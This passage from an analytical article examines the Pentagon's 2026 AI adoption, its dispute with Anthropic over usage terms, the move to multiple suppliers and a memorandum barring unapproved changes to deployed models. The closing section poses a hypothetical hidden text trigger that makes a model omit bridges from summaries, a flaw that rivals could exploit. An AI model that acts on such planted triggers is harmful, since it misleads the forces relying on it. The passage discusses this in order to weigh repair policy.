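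Some delays come from paperwork, which the CDAO wants AI to take over. Its chief, Cameron Stanley, has described a pilot in which AI agents do part of the compliance work for authorisations to operate. Testing should improve if the agents fill in forms and engineers use the time saved to attack the system. But if the agents also judge whether the evidence is good enough, a language model's plausible-sounding mistakes could end up in the approval itself.

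Officials argue that inaction is also a risk. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" and repeated that moving too slowly was the greater danger. GAO's findings give him some support. A council that did not meet for more than half a year provided no protection during that time, and writing a new charter will not by itself reveal a flaw in a truck detector. Delay can also push people towards worse tools. If the official portal offers only an old model, some staff will probably use a public chatbot that the department does not control.

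Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, took the opposite view in a letter of 21 September. They feared that the Pentagon was putting adoption and experiments ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times. Owen Daniels of CSET argues that the Pentagon doesn't have to choose between adoption and governance, because operators learn from testing what a system can and cannot do, which makes it more useful in combat. His argument is strongest for weapons and targeting, where a wrong answer can kill someone, but Hegseth's impatience seems reasonable for a tool that shortens emails.

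### The dispute with Anthropic

A unit can lose a working AI system because the supplier withdraws it or the government expels the supplier. Either affects soldiers much as a software flaw would, since everyone who uses the system loses it at once. The Pentagon faced this problem in 2026 with Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven. No other company had a comparable model on the classified networks.

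Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Talks failed in late February 2026. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to replace them, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. This designation lets the department exclude a supplier from its contracts, and Congress wrote it mainly for cases in which an adversary might sabotage equipment.

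The company argued that today's models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. On surveillance, it said AI could assemble scattered and individually harmless data into a picture of someone's whole life, which lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. The Pentagon replied that laws and its own policies already governed both uses. It also argued that commanders, unlike a company, answer to elected leaders, and that a supplier with a veto might leave troops without a tool in the middle of an operation.

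Anthropic's first argument is about fragility, and tests could in principle settle it. A contractual ban is a crude safeguard because it depends on one company's judgement and does not change when the model improves. But a developer that has studied its model for months probably knows more about how it fails than a buyer with 30 days and too few data scientists. The Pentagon has a good point about dependence, since any supplier that can refuse a task is a weakness in a military plan, whether or not its reasons are sound.

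The designation itself is harder to defend. Central Command kept using Claude through Maven in the war with Iran after Hegseth had announced the designation. If officials had seriously feared sabotage, leaving the model in their main targeting system would have been reckless. More likely, they had no replacement ready, which supports the Pentagon's complaint about relying on one company but not its description of that company as a saboteur. The department could also have let the contract end and bought from another supplier.

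Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had based its two designations of the company on different statutes. In March a federal judge in California suspended one designation and Trump's order to the agencies. The Turkish newspaper article *ABD ordusunda yeni yapay zeka dönemi* (Yeniçağ) reports that the court found the designation baseless. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. Civilian agencies could therefore keep Claude while the Pentagon continued to remove it.

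Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set a deadline of the end of September for removing Anthropic's models. On 11 September the department was close to moving its last classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case. The request suggests that a smaller panel of judges had ruled against the company. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon does not have to buy its models again.

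The removal took about seven months from the first order, with the full support of the department's leaders. Staff may have worked slowly while the lawsuits and the war went on, so a faster change may be possible. But a force that lost its main language model in the first week of a war with China could not wait nearly that long.

### From one supplier to eight

The Pentagon responded by bringing in more companies. On 1 May 2026 the number of AI suppliers cleared for its classified networks rose from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the unclassified portal at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). According to Yeniçağ, ChatGPT handles long texts, logistics planning and draft policies, while Grok tracks supply chains and helps with strategic research.

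Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms. It also protects the department if one of them falls behind. A senior procurement official told GAO that today's AI market resembled the early market for search engines, when a buyer could easily have committed to AltaVista just before Google took over.

But the eight suppliers do not provide eight interchangeable models. ExecutiveGov names seven companies that serve the more sensitive networks: OpenAI, SpaceX, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. Some of these mainly contribute chips or data centres. If two companies' models run on a third company's servers, a failure there stops both. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses.

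A spare model is useful only if people can switch to it, and switching gets harder as they build more on one model. Users of GenAI.mil have made more than 100,000 custom agents, each with instructions that someone adjusted to work with a particular model. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions. If checking one agent took half an hour, checking 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, or 25 people working for a year. Many of the agents are probably trivial or abandoned, so the department could avoid most of that work by deciding in advance which ones matter.

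A national security memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026 tries to address dependence on suppliers in two ways. It calls for the rapid adoption of advanced models from several vendors. It also forbids anyone to "disable, degrade or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval, according to Engadget. A company could then not switch off a model during an operation because it objected to the target. The ban on unapproved changes also helps testers, because the model in use stays the same as the one they tested.

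The same ban could leave a dangerous flaw unrepaired. Suppose a supplier discovers that a hidden line of text makes its model leave bridges out of summaries. It can repair the commercial version the same day, but a rival who compares the old and new versions may work out what the flaw was. If the military version has to wait three weeks for approval, the rival can exploit the flaw in the meantime. The department could avoid this by approving urgent security repairs within hours, but it would need testers on call to check that the repair had not broken something else.
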